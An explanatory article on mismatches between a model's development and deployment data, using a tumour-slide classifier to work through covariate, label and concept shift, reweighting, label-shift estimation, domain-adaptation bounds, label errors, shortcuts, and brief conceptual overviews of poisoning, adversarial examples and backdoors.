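# Mismatch between a model's development and its deployment: natural and adversarial shift in training and in use

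## What can change between development and deployment

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. During development, its developers collect data, train the model and test it. Deployment begins when they release the model and it starts handling real inputs. Conditions in the two periods rarely match exactly. For example, a hospital may buy a new slide scanner, the mix of patients may change, or somebody may deliberately tamper with the data. The model may then make more errors than its developers expected from the tests, or errors of a kind that nobody had tested for.

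### How developers measure error, and what they assume

Suppose developers are building a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, to find tumours in tissue slides. Three hospitals supply 20,000 scanned slides, each from a different patient, and pathologists label every slide "tumour" or "no tumour". The developers set aside 2,000 slides at random and train the model on the other 18,000, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until its answers on those slides come close to the pathologists' labels. They then test it on the 2,000 held-out slides. If it gets 100 wrong, its test error is 5%, and they release it if they think that is good enough.

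In symbols, let x be a slide, y its correct label and f the trained model. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores each answer; the simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. P_train is the probability distribution behind the hospitals' data, that is, how likely each pair of slide and label is to turn up in it. The risk of the model is its expected loss, an average over all pairs, weighted by their probability:

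R_train(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_train

With the 0–1 loss this is the probability of a wrong answer. Nobody knows P_train itself, so developers use the test error as an estimate of R_train. With 100 errors on 2,000 independent slides, the estimate is good to about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. Patients, though, depend on another quantity:

R_deploy(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_deploy

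Here P_deploy is the distribution of slides and their correct labels in deployment. The test error estimates the risk in deployment as well as in development if training, test and deployment data all come from the same distribution. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) state this assumption explicitly in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning.

The usual statement also requires the draws to be independent. If the 2,000 test slides came from only 40 patients, or if slides from one patient were in both the training set and the test set, the 5% figure would be less reliable than the sample size suggests. A difference between the distributions is harder to deal with, because more data of the same sort cannot fix it. With 200,000 held-out slides from the same three hospitals, the developers would know R_train to within a tenth of a percentage point but would still have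 no measurement from a fourth hospital.

Subtracting one risk from the other shows when a mismatch does harm:

R_deploy(f) − R_train(f) = Σ (P_deploy(x, y) − P_train(x, y)) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The sum runs over all pairs of slide and label, and pairs that the model gets right add nothing to it. The risk rises when probability shifts towards pairs that the model gets wrong. A new scanner shifts probability regardless of where the model is weak, whereas an attacker looks for its weaknesses.

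### Two questions and five settings

These mismatches differ in whether an attacker chose the change and in whether it entered through the training data or through the inputs in use. This gives four settings, and the table gives a tissue-slide example of each.

| | Through the training data | Through the inputs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the change in order to cause errors | Natural flaws in the data: one hospital treats most of the cancer patients and writes on its slides in blue ink, and the model learns to treat blue ink as a sign of a tumour. | Natural shift after release: a fourth hospital adopts the model, and its laboratory stains tissue darker than the other three do. |
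| An attacker chose the change | Data poisoning: someone with access to the archive relabels some tumour slides as "no tumour" before training, and the model learns to miss tumours like them. | Adversarial examples: someone alters the pixels of a finished scan, too slightly for a pathologist to notice, and the model misses the tumour. |

People cause many of the changes in the upper row, for example by buying a scanner, but these changes count as natural because nobody intends the resulting errors. A natural shift can change how often each kind of input occurs (covariate shift), how often each class occurs (label shift) or which answer is correct for a given input (concept shift).

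Backdoors are a fifth setting because the attacker must act during both training and use. An attacker adds slides with a small green square in the corner to the training set, all labelled "no tumour", and later adds the same square, the trigger, to a slide that does show a tumour. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identify backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs in use. The green square has no special effect on a model that never trained on it, and the backdoored model behaves normally on slides without the square. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, define the attacker's aim as a model that gives the correct label y for an input x and the attacker's label t for x + Δ, where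 Δ is the trigger, so a test set without triggers can check only the labels for x.

The columns show where a departure entered. The natural reference point for a departure is the set of conditions the developers mean to serve. A training set of slides from three hospitals is representative if the model will be used only in those three. Once a fourth joins, the same training set is unrepresentative. If the developers always meant to serve the fourth hospital, they collected their data badly, and the departure entered at training. If the fourth hospital signed up a year after release, the departure entered later, when the inputs changed. P_train, P_deploy and the number of extra errors can be identical in both cases.

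Whether the mismatch enters in training or in use still matters in practice, partly because it affects what a test set can reveal. Held-out slides come from the same collection as the training slides and share its flaws, so a model that relies on blue ink will score well on a test set with the same ink. The test set has no slides with the fourth hospital's darker stain.

### Average case, worst case and the threat model

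Because risk is an average, a model can test well and still be far off on rare inputs. Papernot and colleagues point out that the standard guarantees of learning theory don't rule this out, since they concern only expected loss. Suppose that one type of tumour appears on 1 slide in 1,000 at the three hospitals and that the model misses it every time. Those misses account for 0.1 percentage points of the 5% test error. At a specialist clinic where 1 slide in 5 shows that type, the same model would err on about 24% of slides, with no attacker involved. An attacker who knew of the weakness and could choose the slides would submit only that type, raising the error to 100%.

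Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, distinguish three scenarios for judging a model. The average case is the ordinary test score. In the unseen scenario, the data come from a distribution that differs from the training distribution but is not necessarily the worst one, as with the darker stain. In the adversarial scenario, an imagined adversary picks the most damaging change out of a set of plausible ones, which the evaluators often fix in advance. For changes to inputs, the worst-case risk is

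R_worst(f) = E[max ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′ in A(x)] for (x, y) from P_train

where A(x) contains every version of x that the adversary may substitute. Since A(x) includes x itself, R_worst is never lower than R_train. For an adversary who alters the training data, the maximum runs over the permitted training sets, and each candidate set produces a different model. That makes the worst case expensive to find: some of the poisoning attacks that Papernot and colleagues survey have to train a new model for every candidate change.

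The adversary in this definition can be hypothetical. An engineer with no attacker in mind can search for the rotation of a slide that causes the largest loss, which gives a worst-case figure for a natural change. Worst-case testing and adversarial shift overlap a good deal, but they are distinct.

A worst-case figure depends on A(x), which for a real attacker comes from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A threat model for the tissue-slide classifier might be that the attacker knows the model's parameters, can change each pixel of a finished scan by at most 2 of 256 brightness levels, cannot change the training set, and wants tumour slides to be classified as "no tumour".

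For models that make predictions, Vassilev and colleagues list six entries under attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of the inputs in use, control of the source code, the ability to query the model, and a limit on whether the attacker may set the labels of training examples. They use the common terms for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers to queries, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but they defend it as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

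Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker targets integrity (making the model give the answers the attacker wants), availability (denying other users a working service) or privacy. Most attacks that arise from a mismatch target integrity. Someone who queries the tissue-slide model to find out whether a certain patient's slide was in the training set may cause no errors, and privacy attacks of that kind fall outside the two questions.

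A threat model also has to limit what the attacker can do. Papernot and colleagues remark that an attacker with unlimited power over the training data could make a model learn anything, which is why the attacks they survey all work under some bound. The evaluator chooses that bound. A model that withstands changes of 2 brightness levels has not been tested against someone who rotates the slide or smears ink on it.

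### Where the two questions come from

Most research on the natural settings calls the problem dataset shift. The 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) starts from the observation that people use systems under conditions that differ from those of development, while textbook methods assume that the conditions match. Amos Storkey's opening chapter gives the example of a consultancy that sells network intrusion detection software trained on data from four years earlier.

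Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found at least six names for the same basic idea, among them "changing environments" and "fracture points". They proposed the term "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test. By "test" they mean the environment in which the model will work, not the developers' held-out set. The NIST taxonomy likewise uses "testing data" for inputs at deployment. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered two causes of shift the most important: biased selection of the training examples, and an environment that changes over time or from place to place. These correspond roughly to the two columns of the table.

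Security researchers have sorted attacks by stage. Papernot and colleagues treat training and inference (the use of the finished model) separately. They link attacks to distribution shift by noting that in most attacks, an adversary changes the data distribution at one stage so that it no longer matches the other. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by stage, type of AI system, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They also apply this taxonomy to generative models, where attacks include poisoning in training and malicious prompts in deployment. The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

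Chen and Das come closest to covering the full range of changes. They list two robustness challenges for each phase: data poisoning and backdoors in development, and adversarial examples and out-of-distribution generalisation (performance on data unlike the training data) in deployment. However, their "data poisoning" includes wrong annotations, imbalance and irrelevant features that arise by accident, as well as deliberate sabotage. The two questions separate accidents from sabotage, which is useful because accidents do not adapt to developers' checks.

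*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) also states that distribution shift can come from an attacker or from ordinary changes in environment, data collection and user behaviour. But most of the 28 open-source tools it catalogues concentrate on evasion attacks, the security term for adversarial examples and related attacks, which occupy one cell of the table.

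### Cases on the border

Spam filtering is the standard example in both literatures, and it shows that the categories can be hard to tell apart. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues introduce dataset shift with a filter that took years to build, during which the types of spam changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify spam under changing environments, yet they describe an adversary who keeps adapting messages to what the current filter has learned. The shift is adversarial because the spammer intends it, and it occurs through the inputs the filter receives in use. It may look like natural drift to an operator who sees only a slow rise in missed spam. The distinction matters when the operator updates the filter, because a spammer, unlike a natural source of drift, will respond to the update.

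The distinction between the columns is also imprecise. An attacker can corrupt development without touching the training data. Vassilev and colleagues include attackers who alter the training code or the model's parameters directly, for instance as suppliers of a ready-made model. Such an attack belongs with the training-side settings, even if every training example is sound.

Shifts in training and in use are harder to separate when a model keeps learning after release, because its inputs in use become training data. Chen and Liu note that a deployed model can go back into training whenever its owners update it. Papernot and colleagues warn that in online learning, where updates run continuously, an adversary can gradually alter a model with ordinary-looking inputs. They cite an attack by Kloft and colleagues on a simple anomaly detector that flagged any input too far from the average of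 recent data. By submitting chosen points, the attackers could gradually move that average, which also moved the boundary of what counted as normal. A laboratory that retrains its tissue-slide classifier every month on newly corrected slides is in a similar position. The darker stain that shifts the inputs in March becomes part of the training set in April, and an attacker's altered scan can enter the training set the same way.

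## Shifts in inputs, in labels and in the link between them

How much developers can do about a mismatch without collecting new labels depends on which part of the distribution changed. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given input. P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(x|y) is how inputs with a given label are distributed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, gives the usual definitions, in which each type of shift changes one factor in a pair, either P(x) and P(y|x) or P(y) and P(x|y), while the other stays the same.

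| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Tissue-slide example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | A clinic sends more slides of a kind that is hard to read. |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | A screening programme sends mostly healthy people's slides. |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | Pathologists adopt a new criterion for what counts as a tumour. |

Label shift usually changes P(y|x) as well. A borderline slide is less likely to show a tumour in a screening programme than at a cancer clinic, because tumours are rarer among the people screened. Assuming the wrong type of shift is therefore risky. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. During a pneumonia epidemic a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia, but a correction that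 assumes covariate shift would hold the probability of pneumonia given a cough fixed. Following earlier work by Schölkopf and colleagues, they suggest assuming covariate shift when the inputs cause the label, and label shift when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

### Covariate shift: weighting the old examples

If P(y|x) is the same in both settings, developers can work out the deployment risk from development data. They start from the definition of the risk, then multiply and divide by P_train(x):

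R_deploy(f) = Σ P_deploy(x) · P(y|x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ P_train(x) · P(y|x) · [P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

= E[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_train, with w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)

The deployment risk is therefore a weighted average of losses on the development distribution, with more weight on inputs that are more common in deployment than in development. Shimodaira (2000) used these weights to fit statistical models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, and the technique is now called importance weighting.

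Suppose a classifier is developed on slides that are 80% type A and 20% type B. It misclassifies 5% of type A slides and 30% of type B slides, so its overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. A clinic then adopts the model, and its slides are 30% type A and 70% type B. If the slides of each type look the same as before, the error at the clinic is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%, even though the model's error rate on each type is unchanged.

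The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for type A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for type B. Among 2,000 held-out slides from development, the model makes 80 errors on type A and 120 on type B. After weighting, the 80 errors count as 30 and the 120 as 420, which gives an error rate of 450 out of 2,000, or 22.5%. The developers needed no labels from the clinic to get this figure, only the share of each type.

Real inputs seldom come in two known types, so developers have to estimate the weights. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) explain in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that estimating P_train(x) and P_deploy(x) separately and then dividing tends to work badly, because it is hard to estimate a distribution over inputs with many dimensions. Their method estimates the ratio directly, choosing weights that bring the reweighted training distribution as close as possible to the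 deployment distribution. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from an online textbook on deep learning, describes a simpler approach, which is to mix equal numbers of inputs from the two settings and train a second classifier to tell which setting each one came from. In a mixture of 100 development slides and 100 clinic slides, 20 of the development slides and 70 of the clinic slides are type B. The second classifier should therefore give a type B slide odds of 70 to 20 of coming from the clinic, which equals the weight of 3.5.

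Developers can also use the weights in training, so that each error on a type B slide counts more. Whether this improves the model depends on how flexible it is. Sugiyama and colleagues credit Shimodaira with the result that covariate shift affects the fitting of a model only if the model is misspecified, meaning too simple to express the true relationship between inputs and labels. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why this holds for models that output probabilities. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true P(y|x), that setting has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it remains the best however often each input occurs. Sugiyama and colleagues argue that weighting is still needed when bigger models are available, because very complex models vary too much from one training sample to another. Developers therefore have to choose a level of complexity, and the validation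 scores they use to choose it are biased unless they weight those too.

Weighting also makes estimates noisier. In the example, type B errors account for 21 of the 22.5 percentage points, but only 400 of the 2,000 slides are type B. The weighted estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, which is no better than an ordinary test on about 500 labelled slides from the clinic. The noise gets much worse as the weights grow. If type B had made up 0.2% of the development data, the held-out set would contain about four such slides, each with a weight of 350, and a single error on one of them would add 17.5 points to the estimate. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends capping the weights. A cap reduces the noise but biases the estimate. With a cap of 2, the estimate in the original example would be 13.5% instead of 22.5%.

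Reweighting cannot correct for types of input that appear in deployment but not in development. Suppose that the clinic's slides are 30% type A, 60% type B and 10% type C, and that the development data contains no type C slides. The weight for type C would be 0.1 divided by zero, and there would be no slide to apply it to. Types A and B contribute 19.5 points of error. Type C adds between 0 and 10 points, and the development data cannot narrow that range.

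The textbook describes a real startup with this problem. It was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to obtain, so the startup used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the students from the patients almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. But the test would have to identify healthy older men as healthy, and because the data included none, weighting the students differently could not fix the problem.

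### Label shift: recovering the new prevalence

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumour slides (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy slides (its specificity). Half of the slides in development showed tumours, but only 5% do in the screening programme that adopts the model. Under label shift, tumour slides and healthy slides each look the same as before, so sensitivity and specificity don't change.

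| Per 1,000 slides | Development (50% tumours) | Screening (5% tumours) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy slides flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Total alarms | 500 | 140 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

An operator who monitored only accuracy would see no change, but the pathologists checking the alarms would find that about two in three were false. Accuracy stays the same here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 85.5%.

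Nobody has labelled the screening slides, but the programme can count its alarms. If π is the unknown prevalence, the share of slides that show a tumour, then

alarm rate = 0.9 · π + 0.1 · (1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8 · π

The observed alarm rate is 14%, so the prevalence is π = (0.14 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 5%. Using the alarm rate as the prevalence would give an estimate almost three times too high.

Lipton and colleagues generalise this calculation to any number of classes. Write ŷ for the model's answer. Since the inputs of each class look the same as before, the model answers each class as it did in development, and

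P_deploy(ŷ) = Σ P_train(ŷ|y) · P_deploy(y), summed over the classes y

With k classes this gives k equations in k unknown class frequencies. Developers get the left-hand side by counting the model's answers in deployment. They get P_train(ŷ|y) from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Lipton and colleagues call the method Black Box Shift Estimation because it uses only the model's outputs. Epidemiologists worked with a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

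The method works only if the shift really is a label shift, every class that occurs in deployment also occurred in training, and the confusion matrix is invertible. A classifier that flags half of all slides at random fails the last condition, since its alarm rate is 50% at any prevalence. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but a poor one makes the estimate less precise. In the screening example, an error of one percentage point in the measured alarm rate becomes an error of 1.25 points in the estimated prevalence. With sensitivity and specificity of 60%, it would become 5 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in the estimated weights that follows the same pattern. The bound falls as the samples grow, and it rises as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible or as the true weights get larger.

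Once developers know the prevalence, they can retrain the model with each class weighted, here by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for tumour slides and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for healthy ones. If the model outputs reliable probabilities, they can adjust those without retraining. A slide with a 90% probability of tumour has odds of 9 to 1. Before anyone looks at the slide, the odds of a tumour were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 19 in use, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%.

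All of this assumes that the shift is a label shift, which the alarm rate alone cannot confirm. Suppose that half of the slides still show tumours, but a new scanner has cut the sensitivity to 20% and changed the specificity to 92%. The alarm rate is again 14% (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 8%), and the calculation again gives a prevalence of 5%, although the true figure is 50% and the model is missing four tumours in five. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) warns that developers often don't know whether a real shift is limited to one type, and that a method designed for the wrong type may misjudge the model's performance.

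### Concept shift: why old labels are not enough

Suppose pathologists decide that a certain growth, which they used to label "no tumour", now counts as a tumour. The slides look the same, and each kind arrives as often as before, but every archived slide of this growth has the old label. Weighting the archived slides differently doesn't fix this, because every slide of the growth still trains the model to answer "no tumour". The held-out test set has the old labels too. If the model's error was 5% and the new criterion changes the label on 8% of slides, the true error could now be as high as 13%, while the error measured on the old test set would still be 5%.

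The same conclusion follows from the most general form of the weights. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio P_deploy(x, y) / P_train(x, y), which gives an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk. For a slide of the growth labelled "tumour", the numerator is positive and the denominator is zero. Where the old pathologists disagreed and the archive contains both labels, the ratio is finite, but developers would need to know P_deploy(y|x) to calculate it, and they can only learn that from new labels.

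Unlabelled inputs don't help to detect a change in the link between inputs and labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which everyone starts to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The photographs stay the same, so they can't reveal the change. The paper describes such abrupt changes as rare. More often the task changes slowly, and developers can train the existing model for a few more rounds on new data, which takes fewer resources than starting again.

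Concept shift can also occur without any change in definitions, if the inputs leave out something that matters. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts image data, where people label different images consistently and most shifts are in P(x), with tabular data, where missing variables make shifts in P(y|x) common. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used US census data to train a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, without using education as an input. They then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Adding the missing variable turned most of the concept shift into a covariate shift,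 so in this case they didn't need new training data from Maryland, but this solution isn't available when the criterion itself has changed.

### A bound that assumes no particular type

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what anyone can guarantee about a model's error in a new setting without assuming a particular type of shift. For problems with two classes, they proved that

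R_deploy(f) ≤ R_train(f) + ½ d(P_train, P_deploy) + λ

The bound holds for every model f in the set H from which the developers choose, for example all networks of a certain design. The three terms on the right are:

- R_train(f), the model's error under development conditions.
- ½ d, a measure of how much the inputs differ. Take two models in H and compare how often they disagree with each other on development inputs and on deployment inputs. The largest gap that any pair of models in H can produce is ½ d.
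- λ, the lowest total error that a single model in H can achieve when its error in development and its error in deployment are added together.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In deployment, the error of f is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which f and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½ d higher than in development. In development, f and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no greater than the sum of their errors there. The deployment error of f is therefore at most R_train(f) + ½ d + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in development and deployment.

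Developers can measure R_train(f) on labelled development data. They can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, using classifiers trained to tell the two settings apart, and Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. But λ depends on the correct labels in deployment, so estimating it requires some of those labels. In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, a classifier that is perfect in development has R_train = 0, and d = 0 because the inputs are identical, yet the classifier gets every deployment photograph wrong. λ accounts for all of that error. It equals 1 because a model that is right about a photograph under the old names is wrong under the new ones.

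Anyone who adapts a model without labels from the new setting is therefore assuming that λ is small, meaning that some single model would work well in both settings. Ben-David and colleagues regard this as the most relevant case for adaptation. The assumption is plausible for many tasks. For example, a person can recognise a tumour under either stain. But no one can check the assumption from the unlabelled data.

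Cai and colleagues found this difficulty with Domain Adversarial Neural Networks (DANN). This method learns internal features that predict the labels in the training data but make training and deployment inputs hard to tell apart, which should reduce d. The task was to classify land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and deployment images from 2016 onwards. DANN reduced the loss due to differences in the features, but the relationship between features and labels then changed more between the two periods, and DANN did no better overall than ordinary training. Removing differences between settings can also remove information that the labels depend on, so a smaller d in the bound may come with a larger λ.

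The bound can also be very loose. In the example with type A and type B slides, H might contain two models that disagree on every type B slide and on no others. They would disagree on 20% of slides in development and 70% at the clinic. In that case ½ d is 50 percentage points and the bound is at least 60%, while the true error is 22.5%. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail.

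Even a few labelled examples from the new setting help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises α times the error on the new examples plus (1 − α) times the error on the old ones. The penalty for the mismatch, ½ d + λ, is then multiplied by 1 − α, but a large α puts more weight on a small, noisy sample. In their sentiment-classification tests, an intermediate α did better than using either set alone or weighting all examples equally.

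### When the types mix

One objection to the classification is that real shifts rarely belong to one type. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) states that joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and that methods for covariate shift or concept shift alone cannot handle their combined effects. A fourth hospital may have a darker stain, sicker patients and stricter pathologists at once. The paper also criticises the classification for ignoring causes, since the same covariate shift can arise in several ways. Liu and colleagues instead sort shifts by cause, into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift.

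Some researchers have responded by allowing more to change at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts that amount to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* covers label shift, covariate shift in a few features, and some combinations of them. On real datasets, its method estimated a model's performance with up to 66% less error than standard approaches. Such methods still need an assumption, though a weaker one, about what stays the same.

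Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift doesn't cover inputs that occur in deployment but never in training. The training distribution does not determine a correct label for these inputs, so there is no earlier label to compare with the new one. A type C slide is clearly a covariate shift, but the usual definition doesn't settle whether it is also a concept shift. Chen and Xia propose matching each training input with deployment inputs, mostly nearby ones, and comparing the labels within each pair. This measures concept shift even when the inputs don't overlap, but the result depends on how one measures the distance between inputs, and the method requires labels from both settings.

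The classification remains useful for finding out what went wrong, because developers can split a single drop in performance into parts that call for different remedies. Cai and colleagues do this by comparing the two settings on a shared distribution S, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both. To find S, they train a classifier to tell the settings apart and give most weight to the inputs that it cannot place with confidence. Let r_train(x) be the model's expected loss on input x given the labels in development, and r_deploy(x) the same given the labels in deployment. The increase in risk, R_deploy(f) − R_train(f), is the sum of three parts:

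| Part of the increase | Where the loss comes from | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| E_S[r_train] − E_train[r_train] | Familiar but harder inputs have become more common. | Reweight the existing data. |
| E_S[r_deploy − r_train] | The same inputs now have different labels. | Collect new labels or add a missing variable. |
| E_deploy[r_deploy] − E_S[r_deploy] | Some inputs were rare or absent in training. | Collect examples of those inputs. |

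The drop in Maryland came largely from the change in labels, which suggested that a variable was missing. Cai and colleagues also trained employment models on samples with too many people aged 25 or under and tested them on the general population. When the sample still included some older people, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When it included none, most of the loss came from inputs that were almost absent from the training data, and training on new data from all age groups raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Because they had constructed these shifts, they could check that the method attributed the losses correctly. Developers facing a shift of unknown origin would need enough labelled examples from deployment to test the model in order to apply the method, but fewer than they would need to train a new one.

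## Natural flaws in the training data

Even without an attacker, a training set can differ from the conditions a model is meant for. Developers may collect an unrepresentative sample, label some of it wrongly, include a feature that happens to predict the label, or use text and images that earlier models produced. A held-out test set usually shares these flaws, as in the blue-ink example.

### Selective collection

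Developers often train on whatever data they can get. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, give the example of a self-driving car whose training data has too few night scenes. Let s(x, y) be the probability that a case from deployment conditions would end up in the training set, and let s̄ be its average over all cases. Then

P_train(x, y) = P_deploy(x, y) · s(x, y) / s̄

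If s depends only on the input, the result is a covariate shift, and if it depends only on the label, a label shift. If s depends on both, selection can change P(y|x) even though every label is correct. Suppose 20% of the borderline slides at a clinic show tumours. The archive keeps all of these, because treatment records refer to them, but discards three in four of the borderline slides without tumours. Out of every 100 borderline slides, it keeps 20 with tumours and 20 without, so a model trained on the archive learns that a borderline slide has a 50% chance of showing a tumour.

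Developers who know the discard rule can correct for it by weighting each example by 1/s, so that a borderline slide without a tumour counts four times. Like any reweighting, this fails for inputs that the training data lacks. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier learns everyday objects from photographs alone, so reweighting cannot correct for the missing paintings.

Selection can have a very large effect in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues compared chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share labelled pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the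 radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

### Wrong labels

Zech and colleagues attribute part of that gap to labelling. Software labelled the Mount Sinai scans from radiologists' written reports and counted a scan as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two datasets used stricter rules, so the same scan could get a different label depending on the hospital.

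Even the datasets that researchers use to compare models contain many wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten popular image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a sample. A flagged label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were errors.

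The estimated label error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches), and was about 6% for ImageNet (photographs). These are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%. In more than half of those cases, though, the photograph fitted both the given label and another one, and only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs clearly needed a different label.

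Wrong labels in a test set can make developers choose the wrong model, depending on how the errors arise. Suppose there are two classes, and a random fraction e of the test labels is wrong. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e = e + a · (1 − 2e)

This rises with a as long as e is below one half, so random errors shrink the differences between models but leave their order unchanged, apart from sampling noise. Systematic errors can reverse the order. Suppose 100 of 2,000 test slides show an inflammation that a trainee always labelled "tumour", and the training slides contain the same mistake. Model A has learned to repeat it, but model B mostly hasn't.

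| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 1,900 correctly labelled slides | 1,805 | 1,824 |
| Repeats the wrong label on the other 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Measured accuracy | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| True accuracy | 91.3% | 95.2% |

Developers who trust the test set would release model A, the worse of the two.

Northcutt and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared 34 ImageNet models on only the photographs whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. The method may explain part of this reversal, because the suggested corrections came from the predictions of a ResNet-50 network, which would favour that network and others like it. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

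On the full test set, correcting the labels barely changed the models' ranking, because only 2.9% of the examples had correctable errors. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9%. The risk of a misleading ranking is therefore greater for a company using its own hastily labelled data than for users of a curated benchmark. Northcutt and colleagues recommend putting the best labelling work into the test set, even if that leaves money only for lower-quality training labels.

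### Shortcuts

A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Suppose half of the slides show tumours, and the cancer ward has its own scanner, which leaves a mark. The presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis on 95% of the slides. A real feature of the tissue gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time. At a new hospital, the mark is equally common on slides with and without tumours.

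| | Model that reads the mark | Model that reads the tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Test slides where the mark agrees with the diagnosis (1,900) | 1,900 right | 1,710 right |
| Test slides where it disagrees (100) | 0 right | 90 right |
| Test accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy at the new hospital | 50% | 90% |

Training favours the mark because relying on it gives a lower average loss than relying on the tissue. A model that uses both features is no more accurate. If the two features err independently, the mark gives odds of 19 to 1 for the diagnosis it indicates and the tissue gives 9 to 1, so when they disagree, the combined odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the mark. The tissue therefore affects the model's confidence but never its answer, and the model still scores 95% in testing and 50% at the new hospital.

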